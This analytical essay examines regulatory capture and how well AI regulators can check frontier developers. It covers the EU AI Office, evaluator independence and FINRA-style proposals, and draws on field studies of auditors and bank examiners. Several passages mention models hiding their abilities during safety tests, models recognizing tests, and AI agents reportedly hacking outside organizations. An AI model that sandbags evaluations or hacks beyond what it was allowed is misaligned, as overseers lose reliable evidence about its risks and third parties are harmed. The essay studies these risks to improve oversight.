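They also suggest closing the gap in skill, which in most countries would mean paying regulators much more so that agencies could compete with banks for experts. But closing half the gap, by raising the less able regulator's skill from 0.5 to 0.6 when the bank's is 0.7, reduces the share of bad banks he spares only from 95% to 88%.

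The third remedy is to protect regulators from career pressure. In the model this works completely, because an official with nothing to lose would admit what he can't follow. Hakenes and Schnabel mention no drawback, but there probably is one. A secure post also protects officials who don't do the work, and ambition is one reason officials build expertise. If neither simpler rules nor better-paid regulators are possible, Hakenes and Schnabel would add a simple minimum, such as a plain capital ratio, to the complex regime.

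### Policy that only the firm understands

The political scientist Nolan McCarty studies fields in which an agency can barely build its own expertise. In *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (2014), he places this problem in the debate that followed the financial crisis of 2007. Some reformers wanted to break up large banks, and their opponents wanted the government to stay out. Congress left the industry's structure alone and strengthened its regulators, an approach that relies on the regulators understanding the industry.

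*The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) presents a formal model in which the firm holds most of the knowledge about what each policy would do. The agency learns only by watching the firm regulate itself. As policy becomes more complex, the outcome moves closer to what the firm prefers. Choosing a tougher agency has a drawback, because a firm that disagrees with its regulator invests less in regulating itself, fearing that the agency will use the results against it. An AI developer might study a danger less closely if it expected the regulator to turn each finding into a new restriction.

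McCarty's evidence is a proof from assumptions, so it can't show how far any real agency has moved toward industry. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, take from his work that regulators pursuing the public interest may still make decisions that seem to favor industry, which weakens the common inference from such decisions to capture. Relying on the firm may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. They add that complexity doesn't always have this effect, and cite American drug regulation as an exception.

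*Regulatory capture and quality* (2017) models an official whose openness to influence gives industry a reason to produce better information. In the model, the best official for the legislature starts out more opposed to industry than the legislature is, but can be won over by industry's good work. Two rulemakings at the American securities regulator illustrate this.

### Cultural capture

Officials may also come to share an industry's view of the world. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) writes that officials are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people they regard as their own group, people of higher status, or people they know socially. This can happen without any dishonesty. Technical complexity strengthens the effect, because people who can't evaluate an argument tend to rely on their opinion of whoever is making it.

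The best evidence for these effects comes from experiments outside regulation. In one, trainee officers in the Swiss army who were randomly assigned to platoons trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted others. In another, researchers labeled some participants "stars", supposedly for their answers to a trivia quiz but in effect at random, and other participants then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game. These experiments show that group membership and status affect how people treat each other, but they don't show that either has changed a financial rule.

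Kwak's evidence from finance itself consists of counts and anecdotes. In 2011 the head of the American derivatives regulator guessed that more than 90% of 475 meetings over five months had been with large institutions or corporations. When the new consumer protection agency visited a bank, an executive mistook someone who worked for the bank's main regulator for a member of the agency's team. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied. This evidence shows that channels of influence existed, but Kwak accepts that in most cases it will be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome. He also names other causes of financial deregulation, including academic theory and presidents who appointed officials already in favor of it.

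Cultural capture may also be harder to reverse than bribery. A bribed official would switch sides for a better offer, but an official who has adopted an industry's outlook often doesn't know where it came from. Kwak suggests outside scientific review and "devil's advocates" inside agencies, but he doesn't expect criticism alone to be enough. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalization was making the system less stable. Senior figures attacked his argument, and the Fed did not change its policy.

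### Capture or honest persuasion

An official may accept a firm's argument because it is a good one. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask anyone who alleges capture to show three things: what the public interest required, stated so that others could refute it; that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's; and that the industry deliberately sought the change and plausibly caused a good part of it. They apply the same test to cultural capture.

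The first requirement is often the hardest to meet. Engstrom (2013) notes that any claim of capture depends on a difficult judgment about what an uncaptured agency would have done. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, observes that the public's and the industry's interests sometimes coincide, so a match between an agency's decisions and an industry's wishes doesn't prove capture. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* adds that there is no accepted standard for how much bias counts as capture.

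A firm that supplies a weak report to forestall a better one meets the test of intent, and so does a bank that shows a red ball in the hope that the regulator can't read it. The tilt in McCarty's model doesn't meet the test without further evidence, because the firm may have done nothing except know more than the regulator.

An agency could test whether an argument's content or its source persuades officials by attributing the same argument to different sources. Officials persuaded by the content should reach the same view when they don't know which firm wrote it. The agency could also plant a serious error in a difficult section of a file and ask officials for two reviews, one signed and one anonymous. Officials who pass the error in both have probably made an honest mistake. If they pass it in the signed review but write "I could not follow this" in the anonymous one, they are protecting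 their reputations. Kwak doubts that experiments are practical for real policy decisions, but an agency could run these on old or invented files.

### A long argument that a model is safe

Suppose that, under version B, the developer whose model scored 47% on the virology test submits a 300-page argument for release. The first part reports a trial with novices, and the second describes filters that block dangerous questions. In the third, the developer argues from an analysis of the model's internal activity that the model doesn't hide its abilities during tests. The analysis picked up signs that the model recognizes tests. A specialist would read these signs as a warning, but the developer describes them as ordinary variation.

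The official who reads the file understands the first two parts but not the third, so she can't evaluate it herself. She could commission an independent analysis, but in soft capture the temptation is to skip it, because it would take months and much of her budget, and the legislature will see a completed assessment either way. She could write that she can't follow the third part, but her superiors and possible future employers would read that. Or she could approve the model, and probably nothing would soon show that she was wrong. If she once worked with the people who wrote the argument, she may trust it without noticing that she is relying on them.

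The developer may not have meant to deceive her. Its staff may have stopped looking when they reached an interpretation they liked. The case would then not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, though the same model would be on the market.

Language models worsen this problem because they make long technical arguments easy to write. In Hakenes and Schnabel's example, halving the cost of each draw raises the share of bad banks that the less able regulator spares from 95% to 99%. The official can also use language models to check the argument, which helps if they narrow the gap between her understanding and the developer's.

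The agency could also adopt a rule that any section the reviewing official can't explain in her own words counts as missing. Officials would be less embarrassed to invoke the rule if it bound all of them. In the urn model, officials who admitted their limits would decide as well as the most able ones. But that result assumes simple sound arguments are as easy to find as complex ones. If the only good evidence that a very capable model is safe is hard to understand, the rule would keep safe models off the market along with dangerous ones.

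## How far AI regulators depend on the companies they oversee

The official in the last example could refuse a release, but she had too little time, money and knowledge to check the developer's argument for it. Real AI regulators resemble her to different degrees. The European Union's regulator has the legal power to demand information and access to models, but few staff to use it. Officials in Britain and the United States have mostly relied on what developers agreed to show them. California lets companies design and describe their own safety practices.

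### A small office with large powers

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, had 140 staff in the first half of 2026. Only 40 of them worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, days before the office gained its enforcement powers. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two units that handle compliance and the risks of the most advanced models. About 40 more posts are expected in 2027, which would bring those units to roughly 111. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the group Pour Demain recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

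Suppose 30 of the 36 people only test models, each for 220 days a year, and developers release 40 models a year that need testing. Each model gets 165 person-days, or about eight people for a month. They could rerun the developer's tests and read its file closely, but they would struggle to design new tests for every model.

Low pay limits whom the EU AI Office can hire. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found job postings in 2025 with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, but AI companies still offer far more. At the time, the office had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Despite the pay, it had recruited 27 technology specialists and had attracted people from Google and the UK's AI Security Institute.

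The office is also trying to write its own tests. A July 2026 job notice advertised for specialists to develop tools and benchmarks for evaluating models (EU Careers, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts began two-year terms in June and advises on evaluation methods, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*.

Until August 2026, the EU's AI Office depended on what companies chose to share with it. Developers of new models already had duties under the AI Act, but the office could not enforce them and spent the year in what WSGR Data Advisor (2026) calls technical compliance dialogues. Access to models was also voluntary. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials, before the AI Office could demand it.

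The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, the Commission disclosed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organizations over the summer. The office had first judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Euronews reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Without legal powers, the office could only have asked again. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) notes, so the companies may still be able to resist.

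### Access by agreement

In 2023, Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The institute began testing models under voluntary agreements with developers and had no legal right to see the models. The US Commerce Department body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation made similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024.

In July 2026, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies in the United States decide one release at a time whether to grant access, and grant it under a non-disclosure agreement. Nguyen is a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi is a former chief AI adviser at NIST, the federal standards institute.

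The US government has begun to design some tests itself. In June 2026, President Trump ordered several agencies, including the Treasury, the National Security Agency and NIST, to build a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities and decide which models it should cover, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train models for these tests. But outsiders can't check a classified result, and developers still choose whether to submit a model.

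California's law on frontier models, SB 53, relies on companies by design. Developers decide how to manage their risks and disclose the evidence, and state bodies verify their claims. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify* that companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that the law should produce evidence for later policy. Verification also requires expertise, some of which California hopes to find in private evaluators. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed one law on standards for organizations that verify AI systems and another creating a registry of evaluators.

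### Evaluators who want to be let back in

Outside evaluators typically sign contracts with the companies whose models they test, so they have an incentive not to say things that could end their access. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who supported the new laws, told CalMatters that evaluators say they "have to be careful" because they want the companies "to let us back in", and she asked what they avoid saying as a result. Her remarks, reprinted in Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), are second-hand and don't identify a finding that anyone suppressed.

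Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $1 million a year and the evaluator expects the work to last five years. If an honest but harsh report makes the developer 20 percentage points more likely to end the contract immediately, the evaluator loses $1 million in revenue on average by writing it. A charity or a government could replace that money, but unless a law compels access, only the developer can let someone test an unreleased model.

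The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for companies to let evaluators work inside them. Evaluators would have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive customer data, and could speak privately with staff and report directly to the board. They would publish their findings and evidence after a time-limited review, in which the company could remove material only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The signatories also want protection against retaliatory lawsuits and funding that would continue after an unfavorable report.

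The letter binds no company, and a developer could still stretch a word like "security" to cover an embarrassing finding. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with evaluators, despite doubts about the field's science and independence.

Some critics doubt that these evaluators are independent. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces links between AI companies, their investors, the charities those investors fund, and the forum's twelve member organizations. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ran a philanthropy's AI program. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the forum's standard on conflicts of interest doesn't cover recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers,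 and can't stop evaluators from worrying about future access.

These links don't establish that anyone softened a report. Bak-Coleman is also concerned about trust, and he borrows a test from the evaluation group METR: would a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of an evaluator's conflicts trust the assessment materially less?

Evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. If a company dismissed a safety researcher over how she shared information with an outside evaluator, her colleagues might stop volunteering problems that the evaluator didn't know to ask about, and readers of the published report wouldn't know that anything was missing. This could happen even if the company had a good reason for the dismissal, such as a leak of customers' data. The dismissal alone wouldn't show that the company had hidden a dangerous finding. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum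 asks for protection from retaliation for evaluators but not for the employees who talk to them.

### Influence attempted and decisions changed

Researchers warned about capture before most of these bodies had any power. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States. Fifteen identified agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence, and thirteen identified advocacy. Metcalf argued in 2025 that AI regulation is prone to capture. Carvão, Adler and colleagues write in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) that capture often works through gaps in expertise and the movement of staff. These interviews and general arguments give reasons to expect industry influence, but they can't show that it changed a particular decision.

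A draft American executive order from May 2026 provides more direct evidence. It would have given the National Security Agency, the Treasury and other agencies 90 days to test new models, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. Commentators in Lawfare considered it about as modest as a federal order on frontier AI could be, since it was voluntary and explicitly ruled out licensing. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, a few hours before the ceremony. Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk of SpaceX and the AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly spoken to him beforehand (The Washington Times, 2026).

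On 2 June, Trump signed an order that the lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), describes as scaled back, with a voluntary review window of 30 days. The shorter window limits what officials can learn. Novices in the virology trial by Hong and colleagues had eight weeks in the laboratory. A trial of that length could just fit into 90 days, but not into 30.

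The decision changed after industry figures objected, but it is less clear that they caused the change. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, credits the billionaires. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that the main reason was Trump's own dislike of regulation, and Trump said he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Companies were also divided, since OpenAI reportedly supported the order (SiliconANGLE, *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback*, 2026). Under Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, there is good evidence of contact and timing but mixed evidence of cause. Someone alleging capture would also have to show that the longer review better served the public.

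Other attempts at influence have failed or pushed toward stricter rules. According to Transformer's "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (November 2026), the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterm elections, while groups that favor safety did well. Anthropic has recommended a lower compute threshold, which would bring more of its own models under the law.

People also move between companies, policy institutes and government. Several of Ziosi's colleagues on *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53, have changed jobs since working on it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has gone from the Carnegie Endowment to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the guide, has joined OpenAI. Michael Chen now works for California's Office of Emergency Services. The guide calls for stronger evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents, neither of which seems to favor developers.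 Still, when companies and agencies hire from the same small group, officials may hesitate to antagonize people they could soon work with.

One way to limit capture is to create fewer regulators. *Law Proofing the Future* recommends relying mostly on general law, such as liability for harm, partly because large technology firms are likely to shape any special rules. But courts usually act after the harm, and judges would also need technical experts, many of whom work for developers.

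### When officials overrode developers

Governments have sometimes acted against developers' wishes despite depending on them. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models. The company temporarily disabled two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies objected that these measures went too far for the safety problems officials had identified, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

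Officials who simply accepted the developers' view of the risk would not have restricted Anthropic's models. But the restrictions don't show that officials understood the risk better than the developers did, since officials who can't assess a danger may overreact to it as easily as ignore it. The administration had also acted inconsistently, dropping a voluntary 90-day review only a few weeks before it imposed the restrictions.

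### A standards body that industry would fund

Complaints about these improvised measures helped revive the older idea of copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it. Thomas (2026) says in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that he proposed an AI version in April and that Google published its own in June.

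In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would probably provide most of its funding. The body would choose benchmarks and treat any model that reached certain scores as a frontier model. Developers would at first submit these models for assessment voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessments had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States.

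The body would develop its first tests in consultation with the developers and update them perhaps every quarter. Later it would build the capacity to write its own tests, which it would keep secret from the developers so that they couldn't train models to pass them. Hassabis also suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

This plan combines a fixed trigger with judgment. Benchmark scores would determine which models the body reviews, and experts would assess the risk. Hassabis expects the frontier label to carry prestige, which would give developers a reason to score high enough to earn it. Once a model had to pass the assessment, developers would instead have a reason to score below the threshold, as under version A.

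The body would depend on developers most at the beginning, when developers would help write the tests and could decline to submit a model. Early choices could also be hard to undo. If companies had spent a year building their safety work around the first tests, they would resist new ones.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead prefers a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed Hassabis's idea, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful" (Fortune, 2026). Companies that the body would oversee may support it simply because they prefer a predictable review to sudden export controls, so their support doesn't prove that the plan is weak.

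Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that he wanted the body operating within months, ideally before the end of the year. The White House was already considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Under that plan, the regulator would report to the SEC, and technology and financial companies would have a larger role in setting safety standards. The administration circulated a draft order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The plan was reportedly still under consideration on 3 September.

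Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a body like FINRA could work but see serious problems in the details. They compare industry funding to the credit rating system before the 2008 financial crisis, in which bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. FINRA's main protection is that public members of its board outnumber industry members, but public members may also acquire conflicts of interest. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also want guaranteed access, because otherwise an independent body can evaluate only what companies let it see. They warn that the people able to test frontier models increasingly work in the private sector.

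Hassabis's text partly addresses the talent problem, since industry money would pay for first-rate staff and enough computing power. The EU's hiring difficulties suggest that he is right about the need. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) adds speed as an argument for such private bodies, because AI changes faster than federal agencies normally write rules, but it acknowledges the complaint that they are opaque and unaccountable.

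Neither reply addresses the developers' ability to withdraw. Suppose five developers each contribute $40 million a year, and both funding and review are voluntary. If one leaves after a harsh assessment, the body loses access to that company's unreleased models and a fifth of its budget. A compulsory levy would pay the same salaries without letting developers threaten to withdraw their funding, and compulsory access would prevent them from withholding their models.

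Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would separate the work into three parts with separate finances: defining what counts as "safe" and "tested", building shared testing tools, and evaluation. Only neutral money would pay for the definitions, but companies could fund the tools, which also affect what evaluators can measure. If companies paid for good tests of hacking and biology but for nothing that detects a model hiding its abilities, evaluators could be fully independent and still miss the deception.

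## What field studies have measured about gaming and discretion

No one has measured how much AI evaluators soften their reports to keep a developer's business. Economists have measured the same behavior among pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, where factories hired and paid the firms that checked their emissions. Researchers have also measured how banks report their own risks, how well officials choose which factories to inspect, and how consistently examiners apply the same rules.

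### Auditors who work for the factory

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, samples the plant's air and water emissions, and sends the readings to the state regulator. The limits are fixed numbers, such as 150 milligrams of suspended particles per cubic meter of boiler gas. Anticipating conflicts of interest, the court that created the scheme barred auditors from serving a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably didn't take all the samples.

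*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed the audit arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. For two years, these plants had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy, so that the least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

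Under the old arrangement, auditors reported particle emissions between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants, and above the limit at 7%. When the colleges took their own readings, they found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Their readings rule out two explanations for the auditors' results that don't involve false reporting. Plants might have cleaned up just enough to pass, or industry might have persuaded officials to set the limit where emissions already were, but in either case true emissions would also have clustered just below the limit.

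Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement reduced false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms. Some false reporting probably remained, because auditors under the new arrangement still reported 39% of plants as just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the colleges' readings.

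Pollution fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or 0.11 if a few extremely high readings are capped. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator mostly reserved severe penalties for extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit. Officials had in effect used their discretion over penalties to set a second limit, much higher than the legal one.

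The researchers introduced random assignment, central pay and repeat readings together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay helped, but by then it applied to every plant in the reformed group. Two years may also be too short for auditors and the colleges to learn to collude.

### A fixed formula with inputs from the bank

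Banks must fund part of each loan with their shareholders' money, called capital, so that they can absorb losses. Under the older German rules, a bank needed €8 of capital for an unsecured €100 loan to almost any company. From 2007, large banks could instead use their own models to estimate the chance that a borrower would default within a year. A fixed formula, which left nothing to an official's judgment, then turned the bank's estimate into a capital requirement. At the median estimate of 0.38%, the bank needed about €5.19 of capital for a €100 loan.

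Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied 45 banks that adopted this approach. Supervisors approved the banks' models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates determined its capital for some loans but not others. The same company might also borrow from two banks, only one of which had moved its loan to the new approach. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default. Estimates for the same company in the same year were 22% to 29% lower when they determined capital.

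Between 2008 and 2012, the banks' estimates of the default rate for loans under the new approach averaged 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of those loans defaulted each year. An earlier draft by Behn and colleagues put the underestimate at 0.5 to 1 percentage points. The financial crisis probably doesn't explain the gap, because in most years the same banks slightly overestimated defaults on loans where the estimates didn't affect capital requirements.

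The table divides the loans under the new approach into four equal groups by the chance of default that the bank reported.

| Reported chance of default | Actual default rate compared with the reported one | Capital per €100 of unsecured lending, using the reported rate | Capital using the actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
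| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Banks underestimated default risk most for their safest borrowers, where the capital formula is steepest and a low estimate saved the most capital. Using actual default rates would have raised the banks' capital requirement for unsecured lending by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Banks that were short of capital also gave lower estimates than banks with more capital did for the same borrower in the same year.

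The banks seem to have known about the risk. They charged an average of 8.8% interest on loans under the new approach and 7.9% on the others, and the difference persisted among loans to the same company. However, Behn and colleagues had to work out interest rates from company accounts for a small part of the sample, so this evidence is weaker than the default figures.

The underestimation was worse for loans granted after the reform, so it did not come only from banks lowering their estimates when existing loans moved to the new approach. In 2010, it was about one percentage point greater for loans from the year after the reform than for loans from the year before. One possible reason is that a model's inputs included subjective judgments, such as the quality of a company's management, and bank staff now had less reason to record bad impressions. If so, a supervisor who reran an approved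 model with the same inputs would get the bank's answer and miss the problem. Behn and colleagues compare the effect to Goodhart's law and say that their paper is not about outright fraud.

The published version by Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) concludes that sophisticated rules may backfire if strategic misbehavior is hard to detect. The evidence doesn't show that the new approach was worse overall than the flat €8 charge, because banks that adopted it increased their lending by about 9% compared with other banks, and the study doesn't weigh the value of that credit against the extra risk. The evidence also counts against supervisors' judgment as well as fixed formulas, since supervisors had examined and approved every model.

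### Inspectors who choose where to go

The Gujarat regulator oversees about 20,000 plants and can't inspect them all often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) measured how much it helps to let officials choose which plants to visit. They randomly assigned half of 960 plants to receive extra inspections. According to a summary of the experiment by the research network J-PAL, each plant in that half was due a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year.

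The extra visits more than doubled the number of inspections, but compliance rose only slightly and average pollution did not fall significantly. A 2014 draft by Duflo and colleagues reports that plants in this group were more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking the limits. But inspectors did not find more plants emitting at least five times the limit, and the regulator did not impose costly penalties more often. According to the supplement to the 2018 article, the officials who decided on penalties didn't know which plants were in the experiment, so they can't have deliberately gone easier on those plants.

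The extra visits found few new offenders because the regulator already knew about many of the worst polluters. When it decided where to send inspectors, it visited half the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might get ten visits. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

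They also found that the regulator had poor information, which is consistent with that result because even poor information can beat random selection. Suppose one plant in ten is an extreme polluter, so a random visit finds one 10% of the time. If complaints and old records raise the regulator's success rate to 30%, it does three times as well as chance but still picks the wrong plant on seven visits out of ten. Better monitoring could therefore reduce pollution further.

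The threefold figure comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment. The model assumes the regulator chooses its visits to reduce pollution as much as possible. A captured regulator could use the same freedom to avoid plants whose owners it wanted to please. That doesn't seem to have been the main pattern in Gujarat, because officials found more extreme violators through the inspections they chose than through the random ones.

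The experiment tested discretion over which plants to inspect, not over what the law requires, since every plant faced fixed pollution limits throughout. In the virology example, the comparable policy would keep the 44% limit in version A and let officials choose which developers' results to check. The experiment provides little evidence about version B, in which officials also decide what counts as an unreasonable risk.

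Gujarat also provides an example of gaming. According to Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, most plants had installed the pollution equipment the regulator demanded, which would have reduced pollution sharply if they had used it. An inspector can easily confirm that a filter exists, but it is harder to know whether it runs between visits.

Regulators may be able to use a statistical formula to choose some of the workplaces they inspect. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a program in which the American workplace safety agency, OSHA, assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. They estimate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many by using machine learning to predict where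 inspections would help most. Training such a formula requires a long record of injuries.

### Two examiners for the same bank

American bank examiners grade a bank's capital, the quality of its loans and its management, among other things. A worse grade can raise the bank's costs. Under a law passed in 1994, state and federal examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The schedule doesn't depend on a bank's health, so across many banks both kinds of examiner should see the same mix of good and bad conditions.

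*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare the grades that federal and state examiners gave the same bank. Federal examiners lowered grades almost twice as often as state examiners, although both applied the same rules. State examiners partly offset this by raising grades more often. The gap was widest for management quality, which leaves the most room for judgment. If state examiners downgraded 5% of banks and federal examiners downgraded 10%, then among 100 banks in the same condition, five would get a worse grade just because it was a federal examiner's turn.

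Federal examiners also led banks to report more bad loans, more capital and lower profits. Some banks began to improve their figures shortly before a federal examination, so the measured gap between examiners is probably smaller than the true one.

Agarwal and colleagues found that local unemployment explained more of the leniency than any other factor they examined, which suggests that state officials worried about what strict supervision would do to the local economy. State agencies also had less money and fewer skilled staff. The researchers found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the possibility that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. An official who spares a weak bank to protect local jobs may be making a mistake, but that is different from serving the bank's owners.

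An earlier draft gave capture more weight. CSBS (2012), the association of state bank supervisors, wrote to the researchers that the draft's claim about supervisors "captured by the constituents they supervise" was insulting and unsupported. CSBS also complained that the draft opened with the collapse of Washington Mutual, a bank that state supervisors hadn't regulated. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect the comparison of grades.

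CSBS argued that the design was flawed because state and federal examiners share information, often work together, and can change grades between examinations, which makes it hard to attribute a grade to one agency. But cooperation should usually bring the grades closer together, so it is a poor explanation for such a large gap. CSBS also pointed out that, in the early draft, the FDIC, a federal agency, was more likely both to lower and to raise grades in the group that made up 86% of the observations. In that group, federal examiners may have been quicker to change grades in either direction, as well as stricter.

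The most serious objection is that harsher grades may not be more accurate, because state examiners may know things about local businesses that federal examiners miss. Agarwal and colleagues have some evidence against this objection. More banks failed in states with more lenient supervisors, and leniency toward a particular bank predicted later trouble there. However, a weak local economy could cause both lenient grades and bank failures, so the evidence doesn't settle which examiners were right.

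CSBS defended human judgment partly by criticizing large banks for trying to quantify all their risks to justify holding less capital. Behn and colleagues later found a similar problem in Germany. Together, the two banking studies give little reason to think that either numbers or examiners are reliable on their own.

### More rules, less agreement

Giving inspectors more detailed rules does not necessarily make them more consistent. *The Politics of Legalism* (1995), by John and Valerie Braithwaite, compared nursing-home inspection in the United States and Australia. American inspectors had to enforce more than 500 federal requirements, as well as state ones. Australian inspectors agreed with each other more often, though they had only 31 broad standards, which covered matters such as whether a home felt homelike.

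The likely reason is that nobody can check 500 requirements on one visit. Inspectors concentrate on the ones they know or care about, and different inspectors choose different ones. If two inspectors each checked a random 50 of the 500, they would have about five in common. With 31 standards, both inspectors can consider all of them and discuss what they mean. A long list of precise rules can therefore leave inspectors with a lot of discretion over which rules to enforce.

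The comparison has limits. The two countries differed in more than their rules, including how inspectors dealt with staff and how often disputes went to court. Inspectors can also agree with each other and still be wrong about the quality of care. The argument concerns long lists of rules, so it doesn't show that officials would apply a single numerical limit inconsistently.

### A few developers and rare harms

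The German researchers could detect underestimated risks because loans default often. Their 2008 sample included more than 51,000 lending relationships under the new approach, enough for over 1,000 defaults a year. A regulator of advanced AI would have far fewer cases. Suppose developers release 40 models a year and report that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe, when the true chance is 1 in 1,000. The chance of five years without a catastrophe would be 98% if the reports were right and 82% if they were wrong, so the regulator would learn very little from such a record about whether the reports were right.

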